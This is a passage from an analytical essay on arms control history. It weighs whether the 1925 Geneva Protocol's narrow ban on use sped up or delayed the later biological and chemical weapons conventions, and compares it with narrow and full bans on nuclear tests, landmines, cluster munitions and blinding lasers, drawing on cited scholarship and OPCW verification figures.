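No site can receive more than two random inspections a year, and the annual total for a country cannot exceed three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 declared sites can therefore receive at most eight. Every country with 340 or more has the same maximum of 20, so the largest industries get proportionally the fewest inspections. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) lists plans for 200 industry inspections in 2025 and 241 in 2027.

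A chemical can count as a weapon under the Convention even if it is not listed in the treaty's schedules. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin from a South American frog. The head of the OPCW replied that any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon if someone uses it to kill, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

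If one party suspects another of cheating, it can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on that country's territory. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote of its members. After the inspectors arrive in the country, its government can negotiate the boundary of the site for up to 24 hours, but must bring them to the site within 36 hours. Inside, the government can cover equipment, switch off computers and restrict what the inspectors test for, but it cannot use these rights to hide a violation.

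No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. One likely reason is the political risk to the accuser. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect looks innocent, and the Council may consider whether the accuser abused its right to request inspections. Governments have preferred to ask each other for explanations or invite inspectors to their own territory.

### What inspectors have destroyed and what they missed

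The Convention required states with chemical weapons to begin destroying them within two years, to destroy 1 per cent within three years and to finish within ten, with a possible extension to fifteen. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023, more than 26 years after the Convention took effect. By then the OPCW had verified the destruction of about 72,300 tonnes of declared agent, nearly all of it Russian or American.

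This total leaves out most of the weapons that Japan abandoned in China in 1945. By October 2025, teams there had recovered 170,762 items, and the OPCW had verified the destruction of 133,659. The Convention had 193 parties in November 2025. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were not parties, so inspectors cannot check what they have.

Syria shows how much a declaration can leave out. It joined the convention in 2013, after a nerve gas attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. Inspectors verified the destruction of everything it declared, but reported that the declaration was incomplete. The OPCW also repeatedly found that Syrian forces had kept using chemical weapons. A January 2026 report concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General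 to the Executive Council* (2026), inspectors had resolved only 7 of 26 questions about Syria's declaration by March 2026, and more than 100 sites might have been involved.

Inspectors made faster progress after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, because the new authorities let them in. In May 2026 a team found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026) reports the destruction of a first chemical missile in November. Syria lacks the money and expertise to finish alone, and the OPCW depends on voluntary contributions for most of its work there.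 Koblentz's *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) reports that the United States has stopped funding efforts to find and destroy chemical weapons.

In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW confirmed that grenades and soil collected by Ukrainian investigators along the front line contained CS, a tear gas banned as a means of warfare. The OPCW has not said who used it. Ukraine had asked only for help in identifying the chemicals. Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of using them, and the OPCW cannot routinely inspect either country's stocks of tear gas because the Convention lets states hold it for policing.

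In 2018, the OPCW's members gave it the power to identify attackers in Syria, but they would have to decide separately to extend that power to another country. Its staff also cannot open an investigation on their own initiative. Benin, Chad and Mauritania asked the Sudanese government to explain reports of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war. As of March 2026, no member had given the OPCW a sufficiently substantiated request to do more.

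## Did the narrow ban shorten or lengthen the path?

The Protocol could have hastened the production bans of 1972 and 1993, delayed them, or had little effect on their timing. The later negotiations should look different in each case.

If the Protocol helped, the record should show later negotiators relying on its wording and legal authority, war ministries finding gas and germ weapons harder to fund, and talks speeding up when states reaffirmed it. If it hindered, the record should show governments citing it as a reason to go no further, public pressure fading after 1925, and the right to retaliate making states less willing to give up their stocks. If it made little difference, the production bans should have come when the great powers stopped wanting the weapons or could accept inspections, whatever had happened to the Protocol.

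### How a small step might lead to a larger one

Abbott and Snidal (2009), in *Pathways to international cooperation*, argue that states usually reach close cooperation through "way stations", such as declarations, vague undertakings and agreements among a few countries, although they sometimes go straight to it. A government may be unsure how serious a problem is, what its partners are capable of, or how people at home will react. A limited agreement lets it commit only as far as it feels safe and go further once it knows more. The agreement can be limited in what it covers, how many states join or how firmly it binds them.

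The Protocol was legally binding and open to every state, but it covered only use. It also fell short of fully "hard" law, which *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes as precise, binding obligations with a role for a third party. The Protocol's phrase "other gases" was vague, and no outside body had the power to interpret or apply it.

Governments did learn something after the 1925 ban. League committees studied the dual-use questions it had left open, and by 1933 they had an early version of the general purpose criterion. But production bans took another 39 years for biological weapons and 60 for chemical weapons, which suggests that uncertainty about definitions wasn't the main obstacle. The argument that the narrow ban was a step toward a broader one therefore explains the 1920s and early 1930s better than the long wait that followed.

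### Why an easy promise may lead nowhere

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that states keep most of their treaties because most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. They compare this to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it picks easy pieces. They measure a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done, and argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement.

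In one example, two countries would have tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating, so the threatened punishment has to last longer. With the numbers chosen for this example, two rounds of punishment are enough to protect a cut of 5 per cent, but even a threat never to cooperate again cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

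The Protocol's history fits this argument well. Most European armies had little wish to start a gas war, so they gave up little by promising not to, and they kept the promise against one another. Italy wanted to use gas in Ethiopia, broke its promise and faced no serious punishment. Europe's good record after 1939 is therefore weak evidence that governments were getting ready for a stricter treaty.

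States upheld the ban on use by threatening to answer a gas attack with gas. A production ban would also have removed the weapons they needed to retaliate. To move from one ban to the other, states had to find a different means of enforcement as well as make a bigger promise.

Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, tested whether soft agreements grow stronger with time. From a set of fifty environmental agreements, he and his colleagues identified fourteen that began with wide membership, undemanding commitments, decisions by near-unanimity and no coercive enforcement. Nearly a third of these appeared to have achieved nothing. Another seven began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, and admitted more states later. The median agreement in this second group was 53 per cent deeper, on a scale Downs calls relatively crude, and the group's membership had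 grown by an average of 308 per cent.

These figures are a reason not to assume that a weak first agreement leads to a strong treaty. They are less useful as advice to the delegates of 1925, because Downs himself warns that starting with few members may achieve almost nothing in security matters, where a few outsiders can cancel the benefits. A ban on making gas among a handful of willing states would have done little for Poland while the Soviet Union stayed out.

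Weak rules can also get in the way of strong ones. Shaffer and Pollack's *Hard v. Soft Law* shows that binding and non-binding rules often work against each other, whereas earlier scholarship mostly treated them as alternatives or complements. By analogy, a government that disliked a production ban could have defended the Protocol as sufficient, though the historical record would have to show whether any did. The evidence from Downs and his co-authors is about how little an easy treaty proves. It does not show that a partial agreement makes people stop demanding a full one.

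### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers a reason why the Protocol might hardly have mattered. The paper models two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other tries to find out. Inspections have to be thorough enough that a cheat would expect to be caught. But thorough inspections may also reveal where a country is weak, and the inspectors' government could exploit that in a war or an arms race. If deterring cheating takes more inspection than the inspected country can safely allow, the two states cannot reach an agreement.

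In the model, only this risk makes agreement impossible. If inspectors learned only whether a state was cheating, the two sides could always agree, however tempting it was to cheat, because a thorough enough inspection would expose a violation at once. Both would then save the cost of an arms race.

States can limit arms without inspections when they can monitor each other on their own. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies and journalists could see. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory could switch from civilian to military models. Coe and Vaynman do not discuss gas, but the problem is worse with a chemical plant, which may not even need to change its product to supply a weapon.

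A ban on use could still affect how strict the inspections for a production ban had to be. If it made gas marginal to military planning, cheating would bring less advantage and lighter inspections would be enough. If it encouraged states to build large arsenals for retaliation, cheating would be more dangerous and inspections would have to be more intrusive. The Protocol may have had both effects to some degree.

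### 1925: a ban on use as the foundation

Zanders's strongest claim for the Protocol, in *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (Arms Control Law, 2015), is that the delegates discovered they could not restrict any other activity involving these weapons until they had banned their use everywhere. The Japanese ambassador, Matsuda, told the conference that an export ban implied formal recognition that international law already prohibited gas warfare. Colonel Réquin of France thought states might at most forbid exports of certain kinds of filled shell, but never of the chemicals themselves.

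The logic is sound, but a treaty can ban use and production together, as the British draft of 1933 would have done. In 1919, Article 171 of the Treaty of Versailles had already stated that the use of poison gas was prohibited and, in the same sentence, forbidden Germany to make or import it.

Without the Protocol, the delegates would probably have left a ban on use to a later conference, as most of them had planned. The Protocol therefore brought that ban forward, perhaps by several years, and it is hard to find a ban on production that it displaced.

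General Sosnkowski of Poland thought the conference had tackled the issues in the wrong order. On the day of the signing, he called the Protocol a great step forward but complained that delegates had tried to control the arms trade without discussing manufacture. In future, he said, governments should settle their security first, which would make disarmament much easier. His speech, which Zanders quotes at length, anticipated the view that relations between the great powers would determine the pace of disarmament.

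There is little sign that the signing reassured people too much. Even before the Protocol was signed, a New Zealand newspaper predicted that the powers would keep their chemical warfare services. Governments did keep them, and other governments set up their own. According to Arms Control Law, the share of independent states with an active offensive chemical programme was never higher than on the eve of the Second World War.

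Gas programmes would probably have spread even without the Protocol, which left them legal. Several European governments had already decided in the early 1920s that helping smaller friendly countries acquire gas was good for their own security, and they worried more about one country gaining a near-monopoly than about how many countries had the weapon. The number of programmes counts against the idea that the treaty had already made gas disreputable among soldiers, although most stocks in 1939 were still small.

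### 1933: a production ban fails with everything else

Less than eight years after the Protocol, the disarmament conference had a detailed draft that would have banned making and possessing gas. Britain, France, Germany and Italy helped write it even though they were already parties to the Protocol. This counts against the theory that the narrow ban satisfied governments or the public. It supports Zanders's view better, because the technical work that began after 1925 had produced a usable definition.

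The draft kept the old right to retaliate, which conflicted with its ban on stockpiles, but the conference collapsed before the conflict could delay an agreement.

The quarrel over German equality and Hitler's decision to rearm explain much of the collapse. Coe and Vaynman give more weight to inspections. France insisted on them to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. Britain resisted, and cabinet papers of 1932 and 1933 show that it feared what inspectors would find. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know.

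British ministers worried mainly about France, which relied on Britain's 1925 Locarno promise to help it against a German attack. If French inspectors saw how little Britain had, France might conclude that the promise was worthless. The ministers had in mind permanent, rigorous inspection of their armed forces in general. Their own draft treaty provided for investigations after a complaint, which would have exposed much less.

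Inspections were possible. Allied officers had closely supervised German disarmament in the 1920s, and both Britain and France thought the supervision had worked for aircraft and land forces. But Germany had accepted it as a defeated country, and the victors were unwilling to open their own bases in the same way.

Without the Protocol, the League's committees might have begun work on the dual-use problem later, and the 1933 draft might have been cruder. It would still have failed, because even a better draft could not have settled the German question. The ban on use neither caused that dispute nor offered a way to resolve it.

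### 1969: germs and gas part company

The Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in one sentence, with the same legal force and mostly the same reservations. Yet the ban on producing biological weapons opened for signature almost 21 years before the ban on producing chemical weapons. If the Protocol had determined the timing, the two bans should have arrived at about the same time, so the gap must come from differences between the weapons themselves. Generals saw some use for gas and much less for germs, and after Nixon's decision of November 1969 the United States was willing to ban biological weapons without inspections.

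This comparison is the best evidence that the Protocol did not determine the timing of the two bans. The Protocol could still have helped both, with other obstacles delaying one of them.

The Protocol probably did help bring about the ban on making biological weapons. Much of the debate before Nixon's decision was about whether American forces in Vietnam were violating the Protocol. Without it, critics of tear gas and herbicides would have had no agreed rule to cite, and the General Assembly would have had no text to reaffirm in 1966. Arms Control Law links the Assembly's resolutions of the mid-1960s to the later conventions. The order of events does not prove that one led to the other, but Britain explicitly proposed its 1968 biological treaty as a supplement to the Protocol.

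The older treaty also simplified the drafting, because negotiators could leave the ban on use to the Protocol and concentrate on development and stockpiling. This cannot have saved them much time, since a new ban on using biological weapons would have needed only a sentence and few governments would have opposed it.

The Protocol also caused a delay, because the Senate's argument with the White House over tear gas held up the Biological Weapons Convention too. The Convention needed American ratification to take effect, so the dispute may account for part of the three years it took to enter into force after it opened for signature. This is the clearest case of the narrow treaty directly delaying a fuller one, though the delay came from the Protocol's vague wording rather than its narrow scope.

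Coe and Vaynman's theory works less well here. Biological production is very hard to see from outside, so a ban without inspections should have been possible only if cheating offered little advantage. American leaders evidently thought this was the case, but Soviet leaders disagreed and expanded their programme. Downs and colleagues explain the outcome better. The United States had already decided to give up its biological weapons, so the treaty required little more of it. The Soviet Union cheated on what was, for it, a deep commitment with almost no enforcement.

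### 1989: the Protocol restored, the stocks still there

By the time 149 states met in Paris in January 1989, Iraq had been violating the Protocol for years. Because the ban already existed, Iran could appeal to it and UN experts could judge their findings against it. Zanders adds that after the conference, governments came to understand the ban as covering civil wars too, so that no state could repeat Iraq's attacks on its Kurdish population unchallenged. The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court used the Protocol's wording and made chemical warfare a war crime.

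All of these changes strengthened the ban on use, but their effect on the production ban is harder to find. If reaffirming the Protocol had driven the negotiations, they should have sped up after the Paris conference, but Bernauer found no progress on the main political disputes all year. The Soviet Union had made its most important concession, accepting mandatory inspections, in August 1987, almost a year and a half before the conference.

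The same change was happening in talks on missiles. In 1987 the superpowers agreed to abolish their land-based intermediate-range missiles. According to Coe and Vaynman, the talks had stalled earlier in the decade because both sides feared inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials had proposed these inspections but eventually decided they could not accept them. Negotiators then found ways for inspections to reveal less, including a sensor that could identify a banned missile as it left a factory without showing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

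No earlier ban on use had prepared the way for that treaty. Inspections became acceptable for missiles and chemical weapons in the same few years, which suggests that Soviet politics and better inspection methods led to both. The Chemical Weapons Convention solved the problem in similar ways, by protecting sensitive equipment and leaving inspections to an international organisation. Coe and Vaynman identify such a third party as one way to ease the problem, provided both sides trust it.

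The habit of thinking in terms of retaliation slowed the last stage, when France and then the United States sought to keep some stocks for a time. President Bush gave up the right to retaliate only in May 1991, 45 months after the Soviet concession on inspections. Negotiators also had other disputes to settle in that time, so retaliation cannot explain the whole delay. Even without the Protocol, any army facing an enemy with gas would have wanted some of its own. But for sixty years the reservations had allowed governments to regard keeping gas for retaliation as compatible with opposing gas warfare.

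Without the Protocol, Halabja would still have horrified the public, and the Soviet Union would still have changed. Diplomats would have had more trouble explaining which rule Iraq had broken. They might have spent part of the 1980s arguing over whether to ban use at all, particularly if some governments had wanted to keep gas for retaliation. Because the Protocol had largely settled the question of first use, diplomats could argue about stocks and inspections instead.

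### Zanders's case for the Protocol

Zanders concludes that the Protocol prepared the ground for disarmament by quietly pushing chemical weapons to the edge of military doctrine and keeping biological weapons from becoming more prominent. He argues that governments found it increasingly difficult to justify spending money on these weapons after announcing that they would not use them first. He regards this as beyond question, but in his 2025 study he leaves the detailed analysis of national decisions to a later volume, so his claim is more confident than the evidence in that study warrants.

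The years before 1939 support him to some extent. Armies trained mainly in defence against gas, and no country had enough of it to begin a gas war with confidence. The Cold War supports him much less, because the United States and the Soviet Union built up large stocks of nerve agents, and the American government was still planning to produce new binary weapons in the 1980s. The promise not to strike first did not stop governments from funding these programmes. The Soviet Union spent heavily on biological weapons even after promising not to possess them.

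He also cites the lack of progress on abolishing nuclear weapons as a sign of how much a ban on use matters. The comparison is hard to interpret because governments value nuclear weapons far more than gas, and would probably have been slower to give them up even if a treaty had banned their use in 1946.

The most serious case against him combines Downs's general finding that soft agreements often fail to grow stronger with Robinson's history of the Second World War, in which the Protocol let governments present their arsenals as the means of enforcing the ban. But neither claims that the Protocol prevented a production ban, and Robinson thought that the law had slowed the acceptance of gas as an ordinary weapon. To show that the Protocol caused a long delay, a critic would need to identify a time when governments were otherwise ready to ban production but held back because they already had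 a ban on use, and none of the four turning points fits that description.

The effects visible in the record sped up or delayed the later bans by years, not decades. The Protocol helped start the technical work of 1926 to 1933 and gave the debate of the 1960s a focus. Its wording then delayed the biological convention, and the right to retaliate complicated the end of the chemical talks. The much longer gaps between these events coincided with war, failed plans for general disarmament, and Soviet refusal to admit inspectors.

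### When a delay is worth accepting

Even a pledge that delays a full ban can be worthwhile if it prevents enough harm in the meantime. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off.

Suppose a weapon causes harm *d* every year until governments agree on a full ban, and the chance of a full ban in any year is *h*. The average wait is then 1/*h* years, and the expected total harm is *d*/*h*. Now suppose governments make a narrow pledge that cuts the yearly harm by a share *r* and changes the yearly chance of a full ban from *h* to *k*. The expected total harm becomes *d*(1 − *r*)/*k*, so the pledge reduces it if *k*/*h* is greater than 1 − *r*.

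| Case | Yearly chance of a full ban | Harm avoided each year | Average wait | Expected total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 2% | None | 50 years | 50*d* |
| Pledge halves harm and leaves the chance unchanged | 2% | 50% | 50 years | 25*d* |
| Pledge halves harm but makes a full ban less likely | 1.4% | 50% | 71 years | 36*d* |
| Pledge cuts harm by a tenth and makes a full ban less likely | 1.4% | 10% | 71 years | 64*d* |
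| Pledge prevents no harm and makes a full ban less likely | 1.4% | None | 71 years | 71*d* |

In the third case, the full ban comes 21 years later, but total harm is still lower. With the same delay, a pledge has to prevent at least 30 per cent of the yearly harm to be worth making. If it prevents none, its only effect is to delay the full ban, and the chance of a full ban within ten years falls from about 18 to 13 per cent.

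The historical evidence suggests that *k* was close to *h* for the Protocol. If the Protocol had lengthened an expected wait of 50 years to 55, it would have needed to prevent only about 9 per cent of the harm to be worthwhile. It may well have prevented that much in Europe, where it gave governments a ready-made promise to exchange in September 1939, although fear of retaliation probably prevented more. It prevented little or nothing in Ethiopia and China.

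In the model, the harm and the chance of a full ban stay the same every year, which makes slow progress look better than it is. Opportunities for disarmament come in clusters, after wars or when a hostile government changes course, and a delay of two years can mean missing one altogether. Weapons also change while governments wait. If the yearly harm grows by 1 per cent a year, the expected total without a pledge rises from 50*d* to 98*d*. With the pledge that halves harm but lowers the yearly chance of a full ban to 1.4 per cent, it rises from 36*d* to 121*d*, so the pledge now increases the expected total harm. Gas did become deadlier after 1925. German chemists discovered tabun in 1936, and the Protocol allowed every state to keep searching for deadlier agents.

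## What followed other narrow weapons bans

One treaty's history cannot show whether narrow bans generally speed up fuller ones, delay them or make little difference. Since 1925 governments have also made narrow rules on nuclear tests, landmines and blinding lasers. A fuller ban on nuclear tests followed after 33 years and one on landmines after 17, but there is still no fuller ban on laser weapons. A group of states went almost directly to a full ban on cluster munitions.

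### Nuclear tests

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll with about twice the expected force and showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive debris. One of the crew later died. The accident prompted the first calls for a test ban separate from general disarmament. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a complete ban in October 1958 and stopped testing while they talked.

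*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) uses declassified American documents to show that inspection was the main obstacle. Other countries could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from a distance, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake. The Americans at first wanted about 20 inspections a year. They later regarded 8 to 10 as enough, and President John F. Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered 2 or 3. Part of the disagreement arose because US Air Force analysts had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes that inspectors might have to tell apart from tests. Secrecy delayed the correction for several years.

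In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and accepted a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The ban needed no inspectors, and the Western powers had proposed versions of it since 1959. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) reports that negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days. As in 1925, negotiators agreed quickly by limiting the ban to acts that outsiders could see.

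A full ban on nuclear tests was much closer in 1963 than a ban on making gas was in 1925, since the two sides were only a few inspections apart. The partial ban may have made it easier for both to stop there. But Khrushchev had a sufficient reason of his own to refuse a full ban. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. Coe and Vaynman find the same fear behind many failed arms talks.

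Kennedy also had to win over his military chiefs, whose opposition could have defeated the treaty in the Senate. They demanded a large and continuing programme of underground tests. Glenn Seaborg, who then headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, called this "a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament" in a memoir quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty*.

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, the three original parties to the Partial Test Ban Treaty carried out 591 tests up to the end of 1963 and 1,199 afterwards, the later ones underground. Their average rose from 31 tests a year before 1964 to 41 a year from 1964 to 1992, though they never again came near the 177 tests of 1962.

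Public interest collapsed at about the same time. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 per cent did in 1965. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, disbanded in 1964 after only 25 turned up. An essay in The New York Review of Books (1970) attributed the decline to the end of fallout, which had put radioactive strontium in children's milk and frightened people far more than talk of universal destruction.

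The treaty was only one cause of this change. The poll figures are six years apart, and relations between the superpowers improved in between. Boyer quotes a magazine editor who cited the easing of the Cuban conflict and the thaw with Moscow as well as the treaty. Even so, Kimball and Boese agree that the treaty reduced public pressure for a complete ban, which is the best evidence in these cases that a narrow ban weakened demand for a full one. The Protocol ended no comparable harm in 1925, so it gave people less reason to stop worrying.

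In the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised to seek an end to all nuclear tests. SIPRI's *Ten Years of the Partial Test Ban Treaty 1963–1973* (1973) described that pledge as a dead letter.

Waldegrave (1989), a British foreign office minister, gave a more favourable verdict in *The Partial Test-Ban Treaty*, 25 years after the signing. He conceded that Britain had wanted a complete ban and that the treaty had done very little to stop the development of new warheads. But he credited it with removing most of the danger from fallout and opening a decade of agreements, including the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The relief after the Cuban missile crisis could have produced those agreements anyway. The health benefit is easier to defend. Burr and Montford cite a US government study that tentatively linked fallout to more than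 11,000 deaths in the United States alone, and a treaty that prevented harm on that scale may have been worth some delay to a full ban.

Waldegrave's article also shows how a government can use gradual progress as an argument against a full ban. Other parties wanted to amend the 1963 treaty to cover underground tests. Waldegrave objected that this went "too far too fast" and preferred the step-by-step talks that the superpowers had just begun. But he also wrote that the West needed underground tests to keep its nuclear weapons effective, so Britain would probably have opposed a complete ban even without a partial one.

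Talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests began again in January 1994, after the Cold War, in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The conference works by consensus, so India was able to block the text in August 1996. Australia then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a history from an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons.

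India could still obstruct the treaty after it moved to New York, because India is one of 44 named states that must ratify it before it takes effect. By September 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Nine of the 44 were still missing, including the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. States have mostly behaved as though the ban were in force, and only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon this century. That restraint now looks less secure, because the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, as Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. The United States had not done so by September 2026.

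### Landmines

The first rules specifically on landmines were set in October 1980 in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with a separate protocol for each type of weapon. The protocol barred armies from aiming mines at civilians or laying them indiscriminately, but they could still make and stockpile mines and use them against military targets. It did not cover ordinary civil wars, where mines did much of their damage.

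Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find that wartime limits that allow a weapon against soldiers but not near civilians have seldom held, and that armies comply better with complete bans. Such limits are especially ill-suited to mines, which stay in the ground after the soldiers leave.

In May 1996 a review conference extended the rules to civil wars, required that metal detectors be able to find anti-personnel mines, and required many of these mines to self-destruct after a time. The conference worked by consensus and could not agree on a ban. Campaigners and the Red Cross thought the changes far too weak. Governments that wanted a ban had already begun to meet separately, and that October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to sign one in Ottawa by the end of 1997. They signed the Ottawa Convention on 3 December 1997. It bans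 the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China did not join.

The 1980 rules probably helped bring about the ban, mainly because they failed publicly. The CCW provides for review conferences, so governments had to meet and discuss mines on a known date, and their failure to agree gave campaigners something to organise against. The 1925 Protocol, by contrast, has no regular meeting of its parties.

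The partial nuclear test ban largely stopped the harm that the public could see, and demand for a full ban fell. Demand for a full ban on mines grew, however, as mines continued to maim people despite the narrower rules. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but if it held more widely, the narrow rules that worked best would be the least likely to lead to fuller ones.

### Cluster munitions

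Cluster munitions are bombs or shells that scatter many bomblets, some of which fail to explode and then act like mines. CCW members agreed in 2003 on a protocol about clearing unexploded weapons after a war, but their talks on restricting cluster munitions stalled. In February 2007 Norway brought together a group of governments that wanted to move faster, and they signed a full ban in Oslo in December 2008.

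Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, identify four ways in which the process that led to the cluster munitions ban differed from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States committed themselves to the goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included civil society groups. Wan and colleagues count 111 states in the resulting convention, which the United States, Russia and China have not joined. Both Russia and Ukraine have openly used cluster munitions. Wan and colleagues argue that the ban has nevertheless damaged the reputation of states that use these weapons, but they do not measure the damage.

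CCW members continued to discuss a weaker rule until 2011, when they failed to agree on a protocol that would have prohibited only older cluster munitions. Many states that had joined the Oslo treaty opposed the protocol because they feared it would make newer cluster munitions seem acceptable and threaten the full ban they already had.

Both the Ottawa and Oslo treaties have since lost members. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined it. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty the same year.

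### Blinding lasers

The CCW's protocol of October 1995 forbids using laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Armies were already using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, but blinding weapons were not in wide use. Lamberth and Scharre note that people regard permanent blinding as unnecessary suffering, which makes a ban more attractive.

The protocol also bans transfers of these weapons, a step the delegates of 1925 failed to take for gas. Its definition is harder to evade than that of the 1899 gas declaration, because it applies even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions. Armies may still develop, make and keep such weapons, and the protocol does not provide for inspections.

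No production ban has followed in 31 years, but demand for one has been low because the weapons never became common. The protocol may have stopped them from spreading, or armies may have found they did not need them. Either way, the lack of a production ban is poor evidence that the narrow ban delayed a fuller one.

### The cases side by side

In the table, the years between rules are counted up to the signing of the fuller treaty. The length of talks covers only the final, successful round.

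| Subject | Narrow rule | Fuller rule | Years between | Final talks | Verdict on the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1925: no use | 1972: no production or stocks | 46.8 | About 4 years | Helped to focus debate in the 1960s |
| Chemical weapons | 1925: no use | 1993: no production or stocks, with inspections | 67.6 | About 9 years | Disputed; Zanders thinks it prepared the way |
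| Nuclear tests | 1963: none in the air, under water or in space | 1996: none anywhere; not in force | 33.1 | 2.7 years | Divided: Waldegrave favourable, Seaborg critical of the price |
| Anti-personnel mines | 1980: limits on use, tightened in 1996 | 1997: no use, production, stocks or transfer | 17.1 from 1980; 1.6 from 1996 | 1.2 years | Campaigners thought it too weak and sought a separate treaty |
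| Cluster munitions | 2003: clearance of unexploded weapons only | 2008: no use, production, stocks or transfer | 5.0 | 1.8 years | Ban supporters later opposed a narrow rule |
| Blinding lasers | 1995: no use or transfer | None | 31 so far | None | No fuller rule to judge by |

The mine and cluster munitions treaties had the shortest final talks because their supporters no longer needed the consent of the largest military powers. The Ottawa treaty needed any 40 ratifications to take effect and the Oslo treaty any 30, so no particular country could block them, as it could with the test ban. But proceeding without the largest powers' consent left states with some of the largest stocks free to keep and use these weapons. The biological and chemical conventions took longer to negotiate, but the United States, Russia and China all belong to them.

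The Ottawa and Oslo treaties also have broad bans but weaker enforcement. Lamberth and Scharre point out that neither requires formal inspections, though both require members to be open about destroying their stockpiles.

### The Uppsala analysis of 128 agreements

Researchers at Uppsala University have compiled a larger set of cases in a database of arms control agreements. They released it in June 2024 and extended it a year later, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. At a two-day research event in April 2026, Wan and colleagues used it to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how the parties check compliance.

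They distinguished four levels of oversight. At the highest, an independent body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency has access and can confirm what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, states can only raise concerns with one another. The lowest level, with no oversight, was the largest group, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements.

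The number of new agreements with independent verification rose sharply to 17 in the 1990s, then fell to none in the 2000s. States made two in the 2010s, including New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues conclude that such agreements need both trust and a shared sense of danger, which existed together from the late Cold War until relations with Russia soured.

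The count gives equal weight to every agreement, whether it governs two superpowers' arsenals or a minor border. It also records what the texts provide, which can differ from what states can find out. Lamberth and Scharre note that the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own intelligence to check compliance with their first missile treaties. By the definitions above, the Geneva Protocol and the 1963 test ban would both fall in the lowest group, even though a nuclear test in the atmosphere is very hard to hide.

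*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026), a related project at the same event, scored verification in more detail but covered only 31 agreements. It used six measures, such as how far inspectors can go and whether they are independent, and let users choose how much each one counts, so a treaty's rank depends partly on the user's priorities. Neither project pairs narrow agreements with the fuller ones that followed, so neither can show whether narrow agreements lead to fuller ones.

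### What the comparisons can show

Data on the length of negotiations would help, but the start of a negotiation is hard to define. The final talks on the test ban took 2.7 years, or nearly 38 if the count begins in October 1958. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* lists agreements proposed since 1945 with their dates of signature and entry into force. Those dates show how long a treaty took to enter into force after it was signed, but not how long governments had spent negotiating it.

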